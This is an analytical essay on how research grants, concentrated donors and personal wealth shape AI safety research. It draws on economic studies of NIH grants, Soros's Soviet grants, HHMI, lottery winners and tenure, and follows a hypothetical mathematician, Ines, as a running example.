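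The condition on the $52 million is sensible for research that is hard to judge. Coefficient Giving can easily check whether Resolution has hired good people and used its computing power, but it may take years to find out whether the research is right. However, the condition also gives Resolution a reason to grow quickly, and a fast-growing team may favour problems that new staff can start on immediately.

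The second is Redwood Research's two-year grant of more than $70 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives $36 million for what appears to be the same organisation, which may be one year's share. Two years is short for Ines's kind of work, although a funder who wants Redwood to expand will probably expect to fund it again.

The third grant, an initial $10 million, will help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that brings top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute aims to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January and to have 30–100 by September 2027. If each mathematician costs $300,000 a year, including all expenses, $10 million would support 30 of them for about 13 months, so the institute will need more money to support anyone through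 a six-year proof.

Nobody can evaluate a long research plan in 12 days, so Coefficient Giving was presumably judging Tsimerman himself. Judging the person leaves researchers free to change their plans, but it favours people who are already well known, as Max Harms admits of his own fund. Ines could benefit if the institute hired her, but on her own she would be competing with hundreds of people for about $30,000.

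### Dependence on a few donors

A researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another, but this helps less when a single donor provides over half of the field's money. Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, critics said it wouldn't support policy work with any right-wing association, people who said strange or controversial things in public, or efforts to stop AI companies outright. They argued that because it didn't publish these rules, grantees had to guess at them and became too cautious. The critics also pointed to friendships between its staff and people at Anthropic, and to Dustin Moskovitz's investment in the company.

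Some of this criticism was guesswork. One critic listed 13 people who had shaped the field and who, the critic believed, couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. One of them, Joe Carlsmith, was on Open Philanthropy's staff. The same critic guessed, with little confidence, that Redwood couldn't get funding either, but Redwood later received one of the largest grants in the field. Despite these errors, the complaint about politics and reputation could still be valid. It is hard to test from outside because funders rarely explain their refusals.

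The donors have taken two steps to address the concern about conflicts of interest, though neither affects friendships or political caution. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna puts it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it would by default donate its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

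Moskovitz has also begun to let other people choose some of his grants. Besides his share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, he planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was on the critic's list, is one of its evaluators. Applicants can therefore appeal to more evaluators, even though part of the money comes from the same fortune.

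Involving more judges can also cause confusion. In 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company first told recommenders the panel could approve or veto grants, then said this was a mistake and the panel only gave advice. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, accepted responsibility. He also acknowledged delays and said the company had not passed on some grants that evaluators wanted to make.

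The company invited panel members from organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and it wanted the views of groups active in the same areas as the applicants. Five of the nine have not agreed to be named. An applicant could therefore lose a grant partly because of advice from an unnamed competitor. In a field this small, it may be hard to find experts who aren't competitors, but the fund could at least tell applicants what the objection was.

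In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth, the researcher who had warned against government funding for alignment. It cited public statements of his that it considered contrary to its values. He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Donors may choose whom they support, but the case shows that a researcher who leaves a company to speak freely can also lose a grant because of something she says.

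Much of the donors' wealth is tied to the success of AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. If AI companies lost value, the two might cut their grants at the same time. The Astralis Foundation tries to avoid part of this problem by combining money from well over a dozen donors and refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

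Small donors could also provide some independence, but they now have fewer ways to pool their money. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it will not rely on its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund when judging the new fund.

### China, where such grants hardly exist

China has almost no grants for AI safety research, and this can keep people from entering the field. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and politics, argues that independent AI safety research there has basically no money. Its writer met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. Their only options were poorly funded PhD places and a handful of jobs, so their interest in AI risk remained something of a hobby.

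Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, so a shortage of rich people doesn't explain this. Under the Charity Law of 2016, charities work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese money, whereas individuals gave 67 percent of the American money. This makes it harder for one wealthy person with an unusual concern to start a field in China, as Tallinn and Moskovitz helped to do elsewhere.

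Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90 percent of their money abroad to raising 80–90 percent at home. On the donors' side, the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not recommend grants to charities in countries considered adversarial to the United States, which presumably include China.

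China's safety research happens mostly in large state-backed institutions. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI. But it also develops its own models, so safety competes with its other work, much as it does inside an AI company. According to ChinaTalk, state institutions also favour people with formal credentials and give less room to ideas that officials don't yet consider important.

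The comparison can't isolate the effect of grants, because China differs from the United States in its politics, universities and job market. Nobody has counted how many Chinese graduates would switch to AI safety if someone paid them, and a writer interested in the subject is likely to meet people who share that interest. The comparison is still good evidence that concern about AI risk doesn't create a profession unless someone pays salaries. ChinaTalk is less convincing about the West, where it describes young people joining a small non-profit and spending years on an unpopular idea. A few organisations now have enough money to support someone for that long, but most grants to individuals would run out within a year.

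## What grants do to research output

The comparison with China doesn't show how much more research a person does because of a grant. Economists have tried to measure this in other sciences, mostly medicine and biology, where public agencies keep records of both funded and rejected applicants.

### Why grant winners publish more

Researchers with grants publish far more than researchers without them. *Determining the Drivers of Academic Success in Surgery* compares 3,850 members of American surgery faculties. Those who had ever held one of the main NIH research grants had a median of 109 publications, compared with 56 for those with only smaller NIH grants and 27 for those with neither. The first median is about four times the last, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the grants caused the difference.

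Agencies prefer people who already publish a lot. Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, followed 6,744 holders of NIH career development awards. At any given time, those with five to nine first-author papers were about 1.6 times as likely to win a major research grant as those with none. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* reports a similar pattern for a European fellowship in molecular biology. Papers that successful applicants published before applying had 53 percent more citations than those of rejected applicants, a gap the fellowship can't have caused. For papers published afterwards, the gap was 22 percent. Comparing only the later papers would therefore suggest that the fellowship helped, even though the winners' lead had shrunk.

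The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts:

gap between winners and losers = effect of the grant + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose grant winners publish 20 papers in five years and rejected applicants publish 14, but the winners would have published 19 without the money. The grant then accounts for one of the six extra papers.

A cut-off score helps to separate the two parts. If an agency funds everyone who scores above 80, an applicant with 81 and an applicant with 79 are probably very similar, especially since reviewers can't reliably rank strong proposals. If output jumps at the cut-off, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Agencies sometimes fund people below the line or pass over people above it, so the jump in output has to be scaled up:

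effect of a grant = jump in output at the line / jump in the chance of funding at the line

For example, applicants just above the line might publish 0.6 more papers than those just below it and be 60 percentage points more likely to get a grant. Each grant would then add about one paper. This estimate applies only to applicants near the line, and a grant might do more or less for someone whom every reviewer rated highly.

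Economists can also use sudden changes in funding to study its effect on output. For example, if a government cuts one field's budget but not another's, they can compare how output changes in each. This comparison works if the two fields would have developed in the same way without the cut.

### One extra paper for $1.7 million

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications, funded or not, for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. It found that winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. This implies that a typical applicant near the funding cutoff would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

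Jacob and Lefgren point out that many rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere. Their study therefore compared an NIH grant with the next best funding rather than with no funding, so the result does not mean that $1.7 million of research produces one paper. Their measure also favours researchers who divide their work into many papers. If Ines spent six years proving a single theorem, a study like this would count her proof as one publication, however important it was.

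Studies in other countries have also found small effects. In Chile, Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that national research grants increased the number of publications but not their quality. Lanser and colleagues (2013) found no effect for a Dutch applied research programme. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that grants to young Russian medical researchers had no effect on their articles, citations or doctorates. When its author combined the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, he found a small effect, but he attributes it to productive young scientists maturing rather than to the grants.

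### A year's salary for $500

Grants made a much bigger difference in the former Soviet Union, where scientists had almost no other money. Soviet funding for science collapsed along with the country in 1991. Some scientists earned $7 a month and others went unpaid. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to help them, and his foundation quickly began paying scientists who did basic research $500 each, roughly a year's salary.

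The foundation wanted to pay within months, so it replaced expert review with a simple rule. Applicants needed at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. They also had to state that they would spend most of 1993 on their research and that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992. The publications already existed when the foundation announced the rule, so scientists couldn't change their behaviour to qualify.

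*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists on either side of the threshold. The programme reached more than 28,000 people. For scientists near the threshold, grants more than doubled publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted. In an earlier version, Ganguli (2011) counted over 26,000 individual grants, which would have cost about $13 million in total, or about as much as eight of the NIH grants that Jacob and Lefgren studied.

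The earlier version also shows that the money did more to keep people in science outside Moscow, where wages were lower and there were fewer other jobs and funders. In Moscow, it seems to have discouraged emigration instead. The foundation gave the best-scoring recipients another $1,000 to share with their teams. This also increased the team leaders' publications, but it seems to have helped some of them emigrate, probably because they could keep up their research until they found a place abroad.

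Doubling the output of someone who has written three papers in about five years may add only a few papers. The grants also went to trained scientists who already had somewhere to work and wanted to continue. The results show that a small grant can keep such people from leaving, but not that it can turn newcomers into researchers.

### Longer and more forgiving support

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports biomedical researchers for years at a time and lets them change their plans. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific proposals. This contrast is close to the one in Manso's model, in which tolerance for early failure encourages people to explore. Manso helped test the model on real scientists.

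*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 investigators chosen by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (in 1993–95, according to Slate) with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators before the appointments, then compared how the two groups changed. They estimated that the institute's support increased publications by 39 percent and papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also wrote more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. An increase in both kinds of paper is what one would expect if the investigators were taking greater risks.

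The estimate is less secure than one based on a cut-off. Howard Hughes picked its investigators carefully, and its judges may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The investigators also received prestige and generous budgets along with their freedom, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer grant. According to the science blog Nintil, the effect may be too large to be true, and the approach is unlikely to work as well beyond a narrow elite. Nintil also reports that Azoulay is unsure how far the approach could expand.

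There seems to be no close replication, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The direction of the effect is more believable, because the increase in poorly cited papers is hard to explain if the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had simply picked better scientists. The result is most relevant to long grants for researchers with a strong record. Someone trying safety research for the first time has no such record, so a funder has less reason to give them five years of freedom.

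### The price of changing topic

Some safety funders want established scientists from other fields to work on new problems. The NIH does something similar when it reserves money for a topic and invites applications. Kyle Myers studied how scientists respond to these calls.

Scientists mostly apply when a call is close to what they already do. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call affected whether a scientist applied about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less.

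In a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a funder would have to quadruple funding, adding $1 million a year, to get a scientist to shift topic by one standard deviation, which he describes as a small difference. These figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year. In the abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". He adds that targeted calls may still be worthwhile because they seem to attract scientists who are more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

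If it costs so much to get researchers to change topics even slightly, a funder who announces a large sum for AI safety should expect many applicants to describe their existing work in new words. This supports part of John Wentworth's warning about projects that are about alignment only in name. It is cheaper to look for people whose current work is already close to the problem. Ines's proof is still mathematics, so a grant mainly has to pay for her time. If a funder wanted her to run experiments on large models instead, the grant would also have to make up for the skills she lacks.

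Myers's sums probably don't apply directly to AI safety. They are research budgets, and a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff, while a theorist needs less. AI companies also offer personal wealth, which might persuade people to move when a larger research budget would not.

### When private money replaces public money

In 2004 the defence agency DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) cite this in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* as an example of a long shift from federal to private funding, and examine how such cuts affect research.

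One study followed about 18,000 people who had worked on grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, through their publications, patents and tax records. It compared researchers whose narrow field had a temporary cut of at least 40 percent in federal money with researchers whose fields never had such a cut.

| Outcome after a federal cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
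| Private funding, in fields that get any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |

The lost publications tended to be more basic and more influential, while the additional patents drew fewer citations than usual. A shortage of money alone should have reduced patents too, so Babina and colleagues think the source of the money also matters. Companies' research contracts usually give them broad rights to the results, while federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a business. More than 40 percent of the patents that went to private firms belonged to the company that had paid for the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

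These percentages don't isolate the effect of private money, because the researchers also had less money overall. The fall in start-ups looks dramatic partly because few researchers ever start a company. The publications come from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers.

The cuts affected only researchers who had not recently won an award, which may be the most useful detail for long-term work. Those with a recent grant could wait until the money returned. A three-year grant would protect Ines in the same way if funding fell in her first year.

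*The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the paper by Babina, He and colleagues, also found that a larger federal share of funding made researchers more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established firm. This is unusual evidence that the source of research money affects where people work later. If this holds in AI safety, companies' grants to universities may also help them recruit researchers.

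### What is known about grants for AI safety

No published study seems to compare AI safety researchers who won a grant with similar people who narrowly missed one. The available figures mostly describe what a grant pays for. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year. Nobody has measured how much of that work would have happened without the funding.

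One of the fund's managers believed that many people who now do useful work on catastrophic risks owe much of their start to the fund. He suggested that readers think of junior researchers they respect and search for their names alongside the fund's. This could show that the fund supported some good people, but it would miss everyone who took a grant and then left the field. It also wouldn't show how many of the successful grantees would have entered the field without the fund.

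The fund has published anonymised descriptions of projects that it narrowly rejected. By following up those applicants and the ones it narrowly accepted, it could find out whether a grant made people more likely to stay in the field. This would take a fairly large sample. If a funder compared 33 people on each side of its cut-off, and 80 percent of the funded applicants and 60 percent of the rejected ones were still doing safety research two years later, the difference would fall slightly short of the usual standard of statistical evidence. With 200 people on each side, the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

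Training programmes have more information about what happens to people afterwards. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of those who finished the programme before that year were still working on AI safety, based on the LinkedIn pages and personal websites of 242 of 292 alumni. About 10 percent worked on making AI more capable. These numbers are encouraging for a field with few permanent jobs, but MATS selects people who already want to do this work, and many of them might have entered the field without it. Someone who moves from one short project to another every six months also counts as still working on AI safety.

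No published survey seems to compare safety researchers' hours, burnout or length of stay by funding source, so we don't know whether grantees work longer hours than company employees or give up on hard problems sooner. A survey of current researchers would be a start, but it would miss those who had already left, who would know most about why people leave. Funders could avoid this gap by asking every applicant for permission to contact them again in three years, whether or not they get a grant.

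### Money and papers don't move together

A dataset from 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, new organisations and important papers. The table gives its keyword-search counts of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before publication. The first row counts each paper once, while the other two come from separate and noisier searches.

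| Preprints per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Training on human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |

The number of safety papers grew about sixfold between 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, the dataset's figure for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million to about $28 million. Counting methods differ between those years, and Open Philanthropy put the 2024 figure at about $50 million, but even that is a clear fall. The number of people working full-time on AI safety also grew more slowly than the number of papers, from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's estimates.

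Grants alone can't explain the growth in AI safety papers. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 attracted many researchers to language models, and companies and universities pay for much of the work. The word "safety" may also have become more popular in abstracts. Counts of safety papers can be misleading, too. For example, training on human feedback became a standard way to build commercial chatbots, and many of the people who now write about it are not trying to prevent disasters.

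The dataset compares topics by calculating how many papers each would have if it produced the field's average number per dollar:

relative attention = papers on the topic / (average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its $1 million in recorded grants. Governance and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) have fewer papers than expected from theirs.

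Grants are only part of the funding for interpretability research, so the figures don't show that its researchers are 37 times as productive. AI companies pay for a lot of this research, and the dataset doesn't count their internal spending. It also keeps investment in start-ups separate from grants. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million from investors, and adding that sum alone to the grants would bring interpretability's score below 1.

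The low scores have similar problems. "Agent foundations" is a much newer term than the research it describes, so a keyword search misses older papers. Almost all of the $97 million recorded for evaluations arrived in 2024 and 2025, and some of the funded projects won't have produced papers yet. Another $326 million went to fieldbuilding, which trains people who then write papers on other topics. The dataset is useful for finding topics that grantmakers rarely fund, but it can't show what a grant accomplishes.

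### Which results apply to AI safety

A grant changes less when the recipient could easily get money elsewhere, which probably explains why Jacob and Lefgren's study found a small effect and Ganguli's found a large one. Ganguli's comparison of Moscow with the rest of the country supports this explanation, although $500 was also smaller relative to Moscow wages.

This part should carry over to AI safety. A well-known researcher who loses a grant in 2026 can apply to another funder or join an AI company, so the loss may have little effect on how much safety research she does. It could still change what she works on and, if she joins a company, whether she can criticise it. Someone in Beijing, or an independent theorist without a famous mentor, has fewer alternatives, so a modest grant is more likely to determine whether that person stays in the field.

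The effect of a grant also depends on the type of work. An NIH grant usually pays for a laboratory with staff and materials. A person who works alone on theory mostly needs living costs, so the Soviet grants are a closer comparison for her. A team that trains large models is more like a biology laboratory, and grants of $20,000 will cover little of its costs.

AI research also moves faster than biology. A researcher can often run and write up an experiment on an existing model within a one-year grant, so the case for Howard Hughes-style funding is weaker for such work, though it is much stronger for a proof like Ines's. AI agents widen the difference between experiments and proofs by making quick experiments easier to run. They also make the effect of grants harder to measure, because researchers will publish more as the tools improve, with or without funding. A fair study would compare grantees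 with applicants rejected in the same year, because those rejected earlier had weaker tools.

Funders of AI safety can also give computing resources instead of money, which may affect what people study. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018–2025 that cite large AI models. They used language models to identify each paper's funders and to judge whether its authors had modified a model, used it unchanged or only mentioned it. Publicly funded researchers more often worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers with private funding, which here includes foundations as well as companies, more often modified a model. Researchers with cloud credits from companies used open-weight models less often, while those with donated hardware or supercomputer time used them more often and more often modified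 a model.

These associations don't prove that credits change anyone's plans. Researchers who already wanted to use a closed model would be the most likely to ask for credits, and nearly half of the papers had no identifiable funder. But some safety work, including most interpretability research, can't be done through a closed model's public interface. A funder who wants more of such work should offer chips, supercomputer time, or cash that researchers can spend on either.

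## Researchers with independent wealth

A researcher who lives on her own money doesn't have to persuade anyone that her problem is worth solving. With enough savings, she could spend six years on a proof even if every reviewer thought it hopeless. This freedom is most useful for conceptual work, which funders often can't judge. But she could also stop working altogether. If she put the proof aside for a year, she would lose no income and nobody would be waiting for a report.

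Charles Darwin's family was rich enough that he never needed a salary. In 1837 he began his notebooks on how species change, and in 1859 he published *On the Origin of Species*. He spent about eight of the years in between studying barnacles. A funder who reviewed his progress every three years might well have given up on him. He published partly because Alfred Russel Wallace had sent him an essay proposing much the same theory.

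Henry Cavendish was also rich, but no competitor prompted him to publish, as Wallace did Darwin. In the 1770s he made several discoveries about electricity, including how the force between two charges weakens with distance, and left most of them in his private papers. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published these in 1879, others had repeated the main discoveries. A grantmaker who required yearly reports would have annoyed Cavendish but greatly helped everyone else.

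We remember both men because they succeeded. Plenty of other rich people had time for science and left nothing that anyone still uses. Without knowing how many tried, we can't tell how often private money leads to a discovery.

### How wealth changes working hours

Economists usually treat working hours as a choice between income and free time. Suppose Ines has 100 hours a week left after sleep and chores. She can earn w dollars an hour, and her savings bring in y dollars a week whether she works or not. If she works h hours, her satisfaction is

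ln(wh + y) + 1.5 ln(100 − h)

The first part comes from spending and the second from free time. The logarithms mean that an extra dollar or an extra free hour is worth less to her when she already has many. Her satisfaction is highest at

h = 40 − 0.6y/w

or at zero hours if the formula gives a negative number. At $50 an hour and with no savings, she works 40 hours. If her savings bring in $1,000 a week, she works 28 hours, and at about $3,300 a week she stops. Until then, each extra dollar from savings reduces her earnings by 60 cents.

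This version of Ines works only for the money, unlike most mathematicians. If she also values the research itself, we can add a third part, 0.5 ln(h), to her satisfaction. The table compares the two versions at $50 an hour. The second column assumes that savings return 4 percent a year.

| Weekly income from savings | Savings needed | Hours if she works only for pay | Hours if she also values the research |
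|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 40 | 50 |
| $1,000 | $1.3m | 28 | 44 |
| $2,000 | $2.6m | 16 | 40 |
| $3,333 | $4.3m | 0 | 36 |

Wealth still reduces her hours, but much more slowly, and in this version she never works fewer than 25 hours however rich she becomes.

The table assumes that someone pays Ines for her research. If she leaves her job to work alone, an extra hour on the proof earns her nothing. She works 25 hours a week whether she has $2 million or $20 million, because her hours depend only on how she weighs research against free time. But she may care more about her own problem than about one a manager chose. If the weight she puts on research rises from 0.5 to 1, she works 40 hours on the proof without pay, the same as in a paid job with $2,000 a week from savings.

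In this model, money mainly determines whether a researcher can afford to work alone, and her interest in the problem determines how hard she then works. A funder might therefore get more hours from a rich researcher by paying her, even though she doesn't need the money. The weights are invented, so the numbers are only illustrative.

### Lottery winners and heirs

Rich people differ from others in many ways besides money, so we can learn little about the effect of wealth by comparing the two groups' working hours. Studies of lottery winners avoid this problem because winning is random.

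Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared players whose prizes differed only by luck, such as those who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) reduced yearly earnings by 5.5 percent, the working week by 1.3 hours, and the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years.

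Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that lottery winners changed employer, occupation or industry. This suggests that money may not free people to try something new, although a $140,000 prize isn't enough to retire on, and few of the players were researchers.

American winners reduced their earnings more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people before and after they won a state lottery. An extra dollar of unearned income in a given year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents, close to the 60 cents in the simple model. In a 2023 version of the study, each extra $100 of wealth reduced yearly household earnings by $2.30 on average, $3.10 in the quarter of households with the highest incomes, and $1.30 in the lowest quarter.

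Most researchers at AI companies would be in the highest quarter. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $1 million would reduce such a household's earnings by about $31,000 a year, or about $11,000 using the Swedish estimates. Even the larger figure is small compared with what AI companies pay, so a windfall of this size would probably lead most people to work somewhat shorter hours rather than retire early. Golosov and colleagues found that the gap between the countries remained when they used comparable measures, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another. Applying either country's estimate to mathematicians is at least as risky.

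Inheritances seem to have a stronger effect on whether people work at all. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) examined American tax data from before and after people inherited. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. This is weaker evidence than a lottery provides, because the heirs of rich families grew up differently from other heirs and many knew the money was coming. A fourfold difference can also be small in absolute terms if few people with small inheritances stop working.

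Money can also help people start working for themselves, which is the closest thing in these studies to independent research. According to IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*, some heirs use their inheritance to start businesses they couldn't otherwise have afforded, and self-employed people tend to work longer hours than employees. But in Sweden, a lottery prize of 1 million kronor reduced self-employment income by 7.7 percent, so winners there didn't generally use the money this way.

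All of these studies measure paid work. If a teacher won a lottery, resigned and wrote a proof at home, her tax records would show only that she had stopped earning. The studies are therefore good evidence that wealth makes people do less paid work, but much weaker evidence that it makes them do less of what they care about.

### Evidence from people who do research

Losing money can affect research too. *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend, 2021) compared innovative workers who had the same employer and lived in the same metropolitan area but lost different amounts of housing wealth during the financial crisis that began in 2007. The workers who lost more became less productive and produced innovations of lower economic value for their firms. Moves to less innovative firms or positions did not explain the decline.

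The hours model predicts the opposite, that a person who becomes poorer will work more. The observed effect was stronger among workers at greater risk of financial distress, which suggests that worry about money was part of the cause. Someone who may lose her house has less attention for an invention, and is perhaps less willing to try one that could fail. If so, the first $100,000 of savings may help a researcher more than the fifth million, because it removes the worry without removing the need to work. This is a guess based on one study of people who lost money, and gaining money might not have the reverse effect.

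Mathematicians who win the Fields Medal come closer to Ines's situation. The medal is awarded every four years to mathematicians under 40, and *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared its winners with similarly brilliant mathematicians who missed it. Luck plays some part in who wins. According to his New York Times obituary, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have received a medal in 2002 if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

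The winners and the other mathematicians had published at about the same rate, three to four papers a year, until the year of the award. Afterwards, the winners published roughly 20 percent less than would be expected from their earlier work and the other group's record. Their papers also drew fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students. Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the drop in papers to winners trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics, where each paper takes longer.

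The Fields Medal comes with only about $15,000, so the cash can't explain much of this. Winners also get better job offers and more research money, which may amount to a good deal of wealth over a career, but the largest change is in status, because a medallist has little left to prove to other mathematicians.

Whether the fall in output is a loss depends on what the winners do instead. Jacob Tsimerman, the medallist whose new institute will bring mathematicians into AI safety, will probably write fewer papers in pure mathematics while he runs it. He would appear less productive in a comparison like this one, but a funder of AI safety would see the change as one of the best things that could happen after a medal.

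Another study, however, found that economists who won the John Bates Clark Medal became more productive. Borjas and Doran suspect that the judges of that prize can partly predict who is about to do well, because economists talk more openly about unfinished work. The same bias in choosing Fields medalists would make the fall in productivity after that prize look smaller than it is.

### What professors do after tenure

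Tenure gives professors a permanent job, though not wealth, so they don't risk dismissal for unproductive years. This security should be the advantage of independent wealth that matters most for working on a long proof.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics for five years before and after tenure. Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, sociology, political science and business. The change came at tenure whether people got it six or fourteen years after their PhD, so age doesn't explain it.

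Tripodi and colleagues suggest that how the work is organised matters. After tenure, the head of a laboratory still has to win grants to pay students and staff, while a mathematician can work alone and may need no grant. Ines resembles the mathematician, so her output might fall too. A self-funded researcher with a team to manage might keep producing at the same rate.

Professors also changed what they worked on after tenure. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic within five years, and their research became more novel. Almost all continued with at least one old topic, but in every discipline they wrote fewer papers on the topics they had worked on before tenure. Security seems to have led these professors to broaden their work, which counts against the expectation that researchers without deadlines will stay longer on one problem. They may have chosen their earlier topics to get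 tenure and then been free to work on what they really wanted. Ines already has her problem, so the risk for her is that she leaves it in year three for one she enjoys more.

The new work was also less influential. Tripodi and colleagues found that the share of papers among the most-cited 5 percent fell after tenure. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) found a similar decline among 980 professors of economics and finance. Their yearly publications fell by about 30 percent in the first two years after tenure. Part of this drop may be a return to normal, because universities give tenure to people who have just had an unusually good period. From the second year to the tenth, publications fell by another 15 percent. The number of papers among the most-cited tenth fell by 35 percent over the same period, while the number among the least-cited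 tenth rose by 35 percent.

Brogaard and colleagues conclude that professors take fewer risks after tenure. They reject extra teaching and administration as a full explanation, since a busy professor would presumably drop her weakest projects first. But a rise in poorly cited papers could also come from more ambitious projects that failed, and Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty directly and found that it increased after tenure. Perhaps tenured professors try more new things but put less effort into each, or know less about the new subjects.

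Unlike the Howard Hughes investigators, tenured professors had more failures without more big successes. This may be partly because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose exceptional scientists, but it also kept reviewing their work and could end its support. A long period of freedom with a review at the end may work better than freedom without review, though the two studies are too different to settle this. A wealthy researcher could ask a few people she respects to review her work every three years, but she could ignore their advice.

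The events in these studies change different things.

| Event | What mainly changes | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery win | Wealth | Somewhat less paid work |
| Inheritance | Wealth, which heirs often expect | Larger inheritances made leaving work more likely |
| Fall in house value | Wealth, and security for people close to distress | Less innovative output |
| Fields Medal | Status and opportunities | Fewer papers, more unfamiliar subjects |
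| Tenure | Job security and some status | More novel work, fewer highly cited papers; total output fell in some fields |

None of these studies follows researchers who suddenly became rich. Most of the lottery winners had no vocation for research, and the medallists and professors were not rich.

### Who can afford to start

Family money also affects who becomes a researcher. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. The gap persisted among children with similar maths scores, so early ability can't explain all of it. In a survey by Allison Morgan and colleagues, American professors were up to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD.

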